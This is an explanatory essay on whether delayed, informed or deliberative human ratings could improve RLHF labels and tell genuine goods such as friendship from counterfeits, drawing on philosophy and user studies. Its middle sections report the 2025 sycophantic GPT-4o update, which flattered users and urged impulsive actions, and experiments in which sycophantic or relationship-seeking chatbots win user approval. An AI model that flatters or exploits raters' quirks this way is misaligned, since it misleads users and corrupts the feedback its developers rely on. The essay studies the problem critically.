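# Delayed, informed and deliberate human judgment as a way to tell genuine goods from counterfeits

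## What are raters asked to judge, and how can a first rating go wrong?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human ratings. A person rates one answer or compares two, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kinds of answers that people rated well. Most of these ratings are quick. Three proposals would replace them with slower ones by asking people again weeks or months later, telling them the relevant facts first, or having them think and discuss before they answer. "Considered judgment" is a general name for all three. Proponents hope such judgments can separate genuine goods, such as friendship or knowledge, from things that merely feel like them.

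### How a rating becomes behaviour

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, and then adjusts it to behave as an assistant. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with people called raters, whose judgments the developer records as data. Each recorded judgment is called a label, and can be a thumbs-up, a score from one to five, or a choice of answer A over answer B. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge answers they have not seen. When the labels are choices between pairs, the developer usually has the reward model give each answer a score r, and fits the scores so that the predicted probability of a rater picking A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A has an even chance of being picked if the scores are equal, and about an 88 per cent chance if it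 leads by two points. Finally, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Nothing in that loop measures what is good for the rater. The reward model learns whatever raters approve of when asked, including their mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on optimization pressure, which is how hard the training process searches for outputs that score highly. A rater who falls for flattery one time in twenty does little damage in a single conversation, but a training process that scores huge numbers of answers with the reward model will find the flattering ones and produce more of them.

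Human raters are no longer the only source of labels. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, described how Claude uses a document of written principles, its "constitution", to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. Developers call this AI feedback because an AI system does the rater's job. People still do much of the rating, though. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe human feedback as still central to this stage of training. In its July 2026 documentation for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions paid workers who do "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

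Raters judge a piece of text soon after reading it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, while the value of an answer often lies in what happens once somebody acts on it. Their remedy is to show raters simulated consequences first. An immediate rating, given during or just after the experience, is adequate for a recipe converted into grams. An immediate rating of advice about leaving a job includes a prediction of how the advice will turn out. Rating an evening of companionship is harder still, because it involves judging what kind of experience the evening was.

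### Counterfeit goods

A counterfeit good looks or feels like a good such as friendship, knowledge or play but lacks what makes that good worth having.

In a counterfeit friendship, a colleague might have lunch with a salesman every day, remember his children's names and laugh at his jokes because she wants his client list, then leave once she has it. The lunches are pleasant, but she has no concern for him. Counterfeit knowledge is often a feeling of understanding, as when a student reads a smooth explanation of how vaccines work and feels satisfied, but can't answer the first question that requires her to use it. People play for the sake of playing, so a man who opens a phone game every night only to protect a 200-day streak is no longer playing. He would be relieved if the servers went down, but it still looks like play to anyone watching, and quite possibly to him.

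A counterfeit is different from a poor example of the real thing. Someone who turns up late and forgets birthdays can still be a real friend. A counterfeit can also have some value. The salesman enjoyed his lunches, and if a survey had asked him that day whether he was having a good time, "yes" would have been accurate. A developer makes a mistake by recording that answer as "genuine friendship" and training on it.

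The definition depends on what makes friendship worth having, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks friendship is nothing more than enjoyable company will find nothing counterfeit in the lunches, at least while they continue. The three proposals are meant to work without settling this disagreement first. They put the rater in a better position to judge and then accept the rater's judgment.

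Quick ratings do badly with counterfeits because the real thing and the imitation can be indistinguishable to the rater at the time of the experience. The difference lies in someone else's motives, in events that have not happened yet, or in a comparison the rater has not made.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Something close to this happened on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as tailoring responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", so that the responses look better without being better. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fullest account of what went wrong, reports that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced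 negative emotions. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, scoring answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written principles and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another signal. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' clicks can favour more agreeable answers.

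A change of weights can make training favour flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90 per cent of the weight and users the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour it even though no rater has changed their judgment.

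OpenAI then used user approval a second time, as evidence for releasing the model. Its automated evaluations looked good. So did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new model while the company tracks their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the company's internal expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their worries concerned tone and style, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the model based on the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

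The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people's clicks reward agreeableness during training, they will also reward it during evaluation. The testers who sensed a problem had spent a long time with the model and knew the company's principles well. Their suspicion is mildly encouraging for considered judgment, though even they did not identify the problem.

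OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the longer account, OpenAI added changes to its release process. It would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B test results looked good, build sycophancy tests into its reviews, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

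It is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memories of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI did not report a training run that isolated the effect of the ratings. The case does show that a developer can withdraw a model within days even though it pleased users in a test and passed the developer's checks. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem among another company's users, who gave above-average thumbs-up rates to Claude conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

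The promised remedy, "long-term user satisfaction", is vaguer than the diagnosis because it leaves open how long users should be satisfied and with what. The salesman, for example, might have been satisfied with his lunches for years.

### What developers say they aim at

Both companies now state aims that go beyond momentary approval. On dependence, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the document says Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the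 way a trusted friend is, since people return to such friends because the friends add value, and not out of compulsion.

OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), "Our goal isn’t to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, rules out revenue for OpenAI as a goal for the model and likens the assistant to a conscientious employee who does not say yes to everything "like a sycophant".

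These aims do not amount to a labelling procedure, which must specify who gives the verdict, when, with what information, in answer to which question, and how the answer becomes a number that a model can learn from. "Would endorse on reflection" specifies none of this. One team could ask users the next morning whether they were glad of the conversation. Another could wait three months, show users a record of their use and have them talk it over with someone. Both teams could cite the same sentence from the constitution, and they might well attach opposite labels to the same conversation.

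Also, when Claude ranks answers by the constitution, any label about reliance is a model's prediction of what a person would endorse after reflecting. Nobody has asked the person, so even if the prediction is good, it is a different kind of data from the person's own verdict.

OpenAI takes it as a sign that ChatGPT is useful when people come back daily, weekly or monthly. But people return to slot machines as well as to good doctors, and a count of return visits alone does not distinguish the two. Neither company claims that its stated aims describe its training. Anthropic tells readers to keep in mind a "gap between intention and reality". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimizing for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It also calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out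 the behaviour OpenAI wants without detailing how training produces it.

### Three proposals and one companion app

The three proposals are attempts to supply the missing procedure. In delayed endorsement, the developer asks the rater to judge the same experience again weeks or months later. In informed judgment, the rater first learns the relevant facts, including any that somebody had hidden. In deliberation, the rater works through structured questions or a discussion before giving a verdict. A developer could combine the three. Each produces a label, so the rest of RLHF could run as before.

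Mara is an invented user whose case helps show what each proposal is for. She has moved to a city where she knows nobody, and she spends an hour every evening on a companion app, exchanging messages with "Jonah". His messages are warm and funny, and they refer to things she mentioned the day before. At the end of the first week, the app displays a question asking whether Jonah has been a real friend to her, and she taps yes. There are four versions of this app, and she gives the same first-week rating in each.

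In the first version, the company has told Mara that a person writes Jonah's messages, but a language model writes them. Waiting will not fix this, because she may well say yes again after a year if nobody tells her. She could also discuss the friendship for hours while taking Jonah's existence for granted. Informed judgment is meant to address this case by telling her who or what writes the messages before asking for her judgment.

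In the second version, she knows from the start that Jonah is software, and the harm comes later. She now spends an hour on the app when she used to call her old friends. The calls become less frequent over the winter, and by spring two of those friends have stopped trying to keep in touch. The company hid nothing from her in the first week, because none of this had happened yet and it could have offered at most a forecast. Delayed endorsement is meant to catch the loss because she is asked in the spring, when she can see what her evenings on the app replaced, provided she connects the two.

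In the third version Mara knows the facts and her friendships are intact, but she has never considered that the app needs nothing from her. It is never ill, it never asks for help with moving a sofa, and she cannot let it down. She would agree to all this at once if somebody pointed it out, but nobody has. Deliberation is meant to bring it to her attention without dictating her answer. She may decide that being needed was half of what she valued in her friends and take back her yes, or she may find that she doesn't mind.

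In the fourth version, months of using the app change what Mara takes friendship to be. In January she would have described a friend as someone you turn up for, especially when it is inconvenient, but by September she says a friend is someone who is always available and never makes things difficult. Suppose the company asks her again in September, gives her every relevant fact, including the one-sidedness, and allows her a long afternoon to think it through. She sincerely says yes, which is right by her September standard but wrong by her January one. People also revise their ideas of friendship for good reasons, so the change does not by itself prove that the app has corrupted her judgment. But all three proposals end by asking Mara, and she now answers by a standard that the app helped to form.

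## Why would considered judgment be a better guide to what is good?

All three proposals assume that Mara will be a better judge of her evenings with Jonah in the spring than in the first week, with the facts than without them, or after thinking than before. Philosophers have defended versions of that assumption since the nineteenth century, usually as part of a theory of what makes a life go well. They disagree about what a good judge needs. They also disagree about whether her judgment discovers what is good or makes it good, which affects whether Mara could ever mistake a counterfeit for a genuine good.

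### What a good judge needs

John Stuart Mill argued that we can tell whether one pleasure is better than another, and not just larger, by asking people who have had both. If all or nearly all of them clearly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, it is the better pleasure. Waiting can make Mara a competent judge in this sense because she had friends before she moved, so by the spring she has known both ways of spending an evening. Another year of confiding in companion apps would not do the same for a fourteen-year-old who has never confided in anyone else.

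Mill added that people can lose the capacity for a demanding pleasure if they have no time or opportunity to exercise it. They then take up lesser pleasures because those are the only ones they can still enjoy. His judges must therefore still be able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure, and in the fourth version of the app Mara may no longer qualify by September. But this condition is easy to abuse. If a developer takes every preference for the app as proof that the user has lost the capacity for friendship, nobody who prefers the app can count as a competent judge.

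In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls defined "competent moral judges" by traits that help a person come to know things, not by what the person concludes. A competent judge has at least ordinary intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider and allows for her own biases. She also understands the interests at stake, either from her own experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them.

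Competent people still give bad verdicts, so Rawls added tests for the verdict itself. A considered judgment follows a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair hearing for everyone concerned. The judge feels sure of it and has nothing to gain or fear from it. It is also stable, meaning competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times. The inquiry makes the judgment informed and the weighing of reasons makes it deliberate, while the passage of time serves only as a check. But Rawls was writing about justice between people with conflicting claims. His rule that the judge must have nothing to gain would disqualify Mara from judging her own friendships, and she is the obvious person to ask. In her case, the rule should exclude only outside stakes, such as a payment that depends on her answer.

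In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposes a test for whether a desire is rational. To test her desire to open the app at nine every evening, Mara would call the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly, and at moments when they could make a difference. The desire is rational in Brandt's sense if and only if it survives this process. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", but only the facts may change the desire, without a therapist's arguments, praise, pressure or loaded language. His test therefore supports giving raters information over time, and it counts against any deliberation in which a moderator steers them.

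A fully informed person's desires are not always helpful, though. A fully informed Mara has no wish to find out who writes Jonah's messages, because she already knows. Peter Railton addressed this by treating the informed self as an adviser. As Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her situation, would want her to want it. Informed Mara would want the actual Mara to find out about Jonah. Railton's adviser also makes no errors of reasoning, so she has part of what deliberation is supposed to provide. Shemmer argues that what the adviser can reasonably want for the person she advises is limited by the information she could reliably convey to her.

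David Lewis thought the judge needs imagination more than facts. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. Mara would have to imagine in detail what it is like to have a friend who needs her, and what it is like to have one who never does. Structured questions might help her do that, and so might a winter of experiencing the difference.

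None of these theories treats waiting as valuable in itself. Time helps Mill's judge because she may live through the alternative, and Brandt's because she can go over the facts more than once. The theories therefore give little support to a developer who asks Mara again after six months in which nothing has happened except more evenings with Jonah, and much more to one who asks her after a month of weekly dinners with a neighbour.

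### Does the judge find out what is good, or settle it?

Suppose an ideal judge approves of Mara's evenings. On a constitutive reading, the approval makes them good for her. On an evidential reading, they are good or bad for her whether or not the judge approves, and the approval is a reliable sign that they are good.

Brandt, Railton and Lewis belong on the constitutive side, Rawls's 1951 account is evidential, and Mill can be read either way. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defines a subjective account of well-being as one on which the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person, rather than merely tracking it. The right sort is usually an informed desire, because people often want things that are not good for them. Sobel's example is a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Rawls picked out considered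 judgments as those "most likely to be correct", and he allowed a well-tested principle to overturn some of them.

If the constitutive reading is right, a fully ideal judge cannot mistake a counterfeit for a genuine good, because there is no further fact about what is good for her to miss. She might still approve of an imitation, knowing that it is one. An ideal Mara could decide that Jonah is not a friend but that an hour of funny messages is a fine way to end the day, and the hour would then be good for her. "Was this friendship?" and "Was this good for you?" are different questions, and raters will give muddled answers if a form includes only one of them.

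On the evidential reading, a person can mistake a counterfeit for a genuine good even after ideal scrutiny. If friendship is worth having partly because the other person really cares, an ideal Mara who feels no lack of care in Jonah is mistaken about value despite knowing every fact. Lewis thought this could not happen. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his claim that we ignore the possibility of values differing from what we are disposed to value because "no such possibility exists". She replies with the ordinary example of someone who cares a great deal about having spotless surroundings but doubts that spotlessness has much value. So people do seem to take the possibility seriously. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though his theory might still be defensible as a proposal to reform it.

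David Enoch has a more damaging argument against the constitutive side, which Sobel sets out in order to answer it. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, any reading would be right and the battery would not matter. Enoch argues that improving a judge likewise makes sense if she is tracking an independent fact about what is good, but not obviously if her verdict creates that fact. Philosophers who say that desires create value, and then insist on informed desires, seem to be relying on their opponents' reason for that requirement.

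Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would actually be like, which isn't yet a fact about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has her rinse her mouth between flavours, varies the order and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester does this without knowing her favourite or assuming that one flavour is objectively the best. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and which one she likes best then depends on her own taste. A desire based on a false impression is, in a sense, a desire for something else. If Mara wants to keep talking to Jonah the person, she doesn't want to keep talking to the software that writes the messages.

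Enoch pressed his original question again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, though he had already granted that his argument does not apply to anyone who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value, as several of his targets did. Even if Sobel's reply fails as metaphysics, it is useful to a developer because it gives a way to compare two labelling procedures without first knowing the right labels. The better procedure gives raters a more accurate idea of what they are rating. A developer can use this standard to detect that a rater misunderstood the app, but not that she understood it perfectly and valued it wrongly.

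### What follows for a rater who is far from ideal

On either reading, a real rater's verdict is only evidence of what is good. Even if an ideal Mara's approval would make the evenings good, the real Mara who fills in the form is estimating what her ideal self would approve of, and she can be wrong.

Her judgment can also get worse as she learns more. Suppose three things matter to her. The pleasure of the evenings counts for +3, the fact that Jonah is software for −4, and the fact that she has slept properly since she started, which she has not noticed, for +2. If she knows only about the pleasure, she says yes. If the company then tells her that Jonah is software, the total falls to −1 and she says no. If she also learns about her sleep, the total rises to +1 and she says yes again. Learning that Jonah is software, a true and relevant fact, moved her away from the verdict she would give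 with full information. Even if full information is a sound ideal, learning more of the facts does not always improve her judgment, and whoever chooses which facts she learns has a good deal of power over her answer.

The two readings do lead to different ways of handling disagreement. Suppose Mara and another user, Tom, get the same briefing about the same kind of companion, and she rejects the companion while he approves of it. On the constitutive reading, both can be right, each about their own life. A reward model that averages their labels would then fit neither of them, so the developer should keep track of who gave which label. On the evidential reading, one of them may be mistaken, and pooling many verdicts could cancel out individual errors. Rawls expected errors to cancel this way when he looked for principles behind the judgments of many people. He also refused to count a verdict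 as considered if competent judges split over similar cases. A developer who followed him would leave such cases out of the training data instead of giving them a middling score.

### Could anyone be that well informed?

The objections to full-information theories mostly come from philosophers who took the ideal seriously and tried to describe someone who meets it.

David Velleman objects in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. Suppose Mara has spent 312 hours with Jonah. That is also thirteen whole days and nights, or one waking hour in sixteen over ten months. These all describe the same amount of time, but "thirteen days and nights" may horrify her while "one hour in sixteen" sounds like a modest hobby. Requiring her to be "fully and vividly informed" does not settle which description she should use,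 so there may be no single thing that a fully informed Mara would want. Sobel's standard of accuracy rules out some bad representations, but several good ones can remain. A developer can ask for Mara's verdict under more than one description. If it stays the same under each, the choice of words did not produce it, but if it changes, she has no settled verdict to record.

Allan Gibbard worried that dwelling vividly on some truths can put a person off something perfectly good. Someone who pictures the digestion going on inside everyone at a dinner party may lose the wish to eat in company, but it would be strange to conclude that company at dinner was never good for her. Brandt could insist that the lost desire was always irrational, but few people will want to agree. A more attractive answer is that the picture disgusted her without teaching her anything about what dinner with friends is like.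 Delaying raters' judgments helps somewhat, since disgust often fades within a week while a real discovery tends to last, but a true fact can also upset somebody permanently. To discount that reaction, the developer has to decide which effects of information count as understanding, which is the kind of decision that relying on raters was meant to avoid.

Another problem is that it is hard for one person to have all the relevant experience. Sobel's earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), calls the approach "unworkable". An ideal judge must know what each possible life would be like for the person living it, but some experiences depend on not having had others. As Sobel later summarised the point, someone who has had many first kisses cannot experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would. If the judge lives the lives one after another, the earlier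 ones therefore distort her experience of the later ones. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and get the memories back at the end. But she may have judged the same life differently from inside different lives, and she has no rule for combining those verdicts.

Connie Rosati (1995) also attacked the judge's authority. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) reports her claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had absorbed every possible life might be so changed that her advice was no more binding than a stranger's. Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her current motivations, even though she may want to become someone with different ones. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among her motivations, so an informed adviser would take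 them into account. This reply works for Mara if she already wants to be a more dependable friend, but it is weaker for someone who has never formed that ideal.

Don Loeb's objections were more practical. *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on this debate by the writer Gwern, reports his points that learning enough could take lifetimes and that a person's judgments may keep changing as they learn more. A theorist can limit the person to the science of their own day, but then what is good for that person depends implausibly on when they were born.

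### Why a judge of two options is enough

Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step and finds that it depends on the premise that the judge must never err. If she may sometimes be wrong, it no longer matters much that she forgets things or occasionally contradicts herself. Gwern collects several replies in this spirit. Mark Murphy suggested that a theory that requires the judge to have less information might escape the objections. Anton Tupa argued that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell proposed a judge who compares lives two at a time, with a points system for ties and for circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Her ranking should be accurate but need not be perfectly precise.

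Comparing options in pairs demands much less of memory. A judge of ten options must make 45 comparisons, but she has to hold only two options in mind at a time. The first-kiss problem remains, because the order in which she encounters the two can still affect her judgment. That is tolerable for most questions about a companion app. Mara has to compare a winter of evenings with Jonah to a winter of phone calls, and she has experienced both.

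Pairwise comparisons also suit the usual reward model, but it handles circular preferences badly. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model treats the three options as interchangeable even though people feel strongly about them. One commenter on Gwern's essay suggested that two lives may be incomparable when equally well-informed versions of a person would choose differently between them. A "can't say" box on the rating form would let raters report incomparability separately from "equally good".

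In the 2009 paper, Sobel still called informed desires the basis of the most plausible account of well-being available, though he granted that serious objections remained. A theory of well-being has to answer those objections because it is meant to cover every possible life. A labelling scheme, which is not meant to do that, needs only raters who are better placed to judge than they were in the first week, in a way that someone can name and check, and who make fewer or less serious errors than quick raters. Experiments have to test whether delay, information and deliberation achieve this in practice.

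Some of the philosophers' conditions are easy to adopt. A developer can follow Mill and prefer raters who have experienced both the real good and its imitation. It can follow Rawls and choose raters for their experience and habits of thought, never for their agreement with the company. Rawls also required that judges not reach their judgments by consciously applying ethical principles, because those judgments could not then fairly test the principles. Similarly, if a company tells raters to apply its own definition of friendship, it can learn from their labels how well they followed the definition, but not whether the definition is any good.

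The theories are much less help with the fourth version of the app, where Mara's own standard of friendship changes. Full-information accounts start from a person as she is and improve what she knows, so they may produce one adviser from Mara in January and a different one from Mara in September. Mill's requirement that the judge can still enjoy both pleasures is relevant, but applying it would take an independent test of what she can still enjoy. A developer can at least ask new users what they want from a friend, keep the answer, and show it to them when it asks again. Mara might read her January answer and say that she has learned better since, or she might be dismayed. If the developer asks her only in September, it will have no sign that her standard changed.

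## Do people see through hollow goods after weeks or months?

Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to ask people like Mara whether a companion had been a real friend, ask them again three months later about the same evenings, and compare the answers. Researchers have followed users of AI systems for days, weeks and in one case a year, but they mostly asked related questions, such as how engaging the last conversation was, whether people took the advice, or how lonely they felt. Together, the results suggest that people change their minds when events contradict them, which often happens after bad advice but may not happen in a hollow friendship.

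### Four weeks with a friendlier model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this for companionship. To vary how much a chatbot's replies invite friendship without changing its other abilities, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a language model's output towards a trait when added to the model's internal activity. Theirs made the model joke, claim feelings and life experiences, and show personal interest in the user. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, produced the warmest version, subtracting it produced a cold, formal one, and three versions fell in between.

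Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions. Every weekday for four weeks, each person talked to their version for five to ten minutes, some about personal and emotional matters and others about government policy, and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19, so early ratings were too high for the first group by about as much as they were too low for the second. People rated the two kinds of model about equally helpful all month.

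This is good evidence that first impressions exaggerate the appeal of a friendly manner. It is weaker evidence for delayed endorsement, because the twentieth rating was still an immediate reaction to the twentieth conversation, though from someone with more experience. People can tire of a friendly manner without deciding that they were wrong to like it at first.

The lead also shrank without reversing. A developer who collected ratings only from people with a month's experience would still, on average, train the model to be friendly, but less strongly. People liked the model best with the vector at half its full strength, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is at a little under a third. On those numbers, even experienced users would reward a typical model for becoming somewhat warmer.

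### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure of having it) from wanting it (the drive to get it again). The two usually move together, but a smoker can want the next cigarette more each year while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split by also asking people every week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The gap between the warm and cold models grew for one question and shrank for another.

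| What people reported | Warm models compared with cold ones | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the conversation was | 11 points higher at first | The lead shrank to 4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Feeling connected and understood | About 10 points higher on average | The lead shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | About 6 points higher on average | The lead grew |
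| Emotional and social health | No discernible difference | Measured only before and after |

A delayed label therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded. Say Mara enjoys her evenings with Jonah at 80 out of 100 in the first week and 70 in the fourth, while her sadness at the thought of losing him rises from 30 to 50. The later label will be lower if the company asks how much she enjoys the app, but higher if it asks whether she would be sorry to see the app close. Training on the answer to the second question would reward whatever made her sorry to lose it. "Would you like to keep using this?" is closer to the second question than to the first, even though it sounds like a neutral way to ask for a considered opinion.

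Of the participants, 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. In the largest group, 45 per cent, both wanting and liking rose. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would want the AI more while liking it less. If the conversations were also emotional, there would be one more for every 11 people.

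Kirk and colleagues also checked the self-reports against behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Growing attachment is not a bad sign in itself. As Kirk and colleagues point out, the excitement of a human relationship also fades while the attachment deepens. They were worried because people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and a month of conversations had brought no measurable gain in well-being. That worry is reasonable, though a month is a short time for a friendship to change someone's score on a depression questionnaire. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final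 week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so it may reflect the parting more than the relationship.

### Does flattery wear off?

Warmth may be an easy case, because its novelty can wear off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement instead, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI that supported their views, a neutral one that laid out several perspectives, a challenging one that argued back, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed situations in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could do some damage.

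People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went on. This was the most important rating, and it rose faster than it did for the neutral AI. If people had learned to see through the flattery, their ratings of the sycophantic AI should have fallen towards those of the neutral one. They also found conversations with the sycophantic AI more helpful than those with the neutral AI throughout, but they did not come to feel better understood by other people.

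This looks inconsistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less understood over time. The two groups of researchers asked somewhat different questions and varied different things, though. People can tire of a chatbot's jokes and invented childhood by the third week, but they apparently don't tire of being told they are right about a family member, or at least not that quickly.

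Participants with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), even though they spent as much time with others. People with the neutral AI felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but that gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI. These differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so it would be unwise to rely much on that measure alone. Still, the results suggest a problem for delayed endorsement. If someone compares an AI with her friends after three weeks, the AI can do better than it did on the first day because her friends have come to seem worse.

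In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. About 55 per cent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants chose quickly, after three short exchanges. Delay is supposed to correct such choices, but nothing in the three-week trial suggests that three weeks would have corrected this one.

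### A year with the app, or two weeks without it

Three or four weeks may be too short for people to see through hollow goods. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest delay. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after about a year. Both times, people were asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

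So most of the people who stayed did not decide after a year that the companionship had been an illusion. The other 108 had stopped using the app, and they are the most likely to have changed their minds, although people also quit apps because they get bored. A company that sends its follow-up question only to active users would miss everyone who stopped.

Users who stayed strongly involved with the chatbots also reported lower well-being at the end of the year, after allowing for how they had felt at the start. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link, as in the second version of Mara's app, where evenings with Jonah replace phone calls. But the associations were very small, and they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so having little company could just as well have led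 people to talk to a chatbot more.

An experiment can get around that problem by taking the AI away. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants and were randomly assigned to do so for two weeks or a single day, with a browser extension blocking the services. Most used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and few of their conversations were about relationships. Even so, loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. That group was still less lonely two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again.

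Zhao and colleagues then asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42 per cent of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. The average effect was small, so many of the people who noticed no change may not have had one. Only 8 per cent mentioned turning to another person for something they would otherwise have got from the AI. The participants knew which group they were in and earned $80 for abstaining, so some may have reported the benefits they expected. Their general mood and well-being did not measurably change.

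The experiment suggests a practical way to meet Mill's requirement that a judge have experienced both pleasures. A developer could ask Mara for her verdict after two weeks without the app, though few companies will want their customers to stop using a product for that long.

### Advice that people can act on

Delayed judgment has a better chance with advice, because people can act on it and see what happens. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect people's judgments at that point. BITE first prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation when they finish it, whether it was about travel, homework or something else. If they later open an email that closely resembles the conversation, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the old exchange and asks whether they would still rate it the same way.

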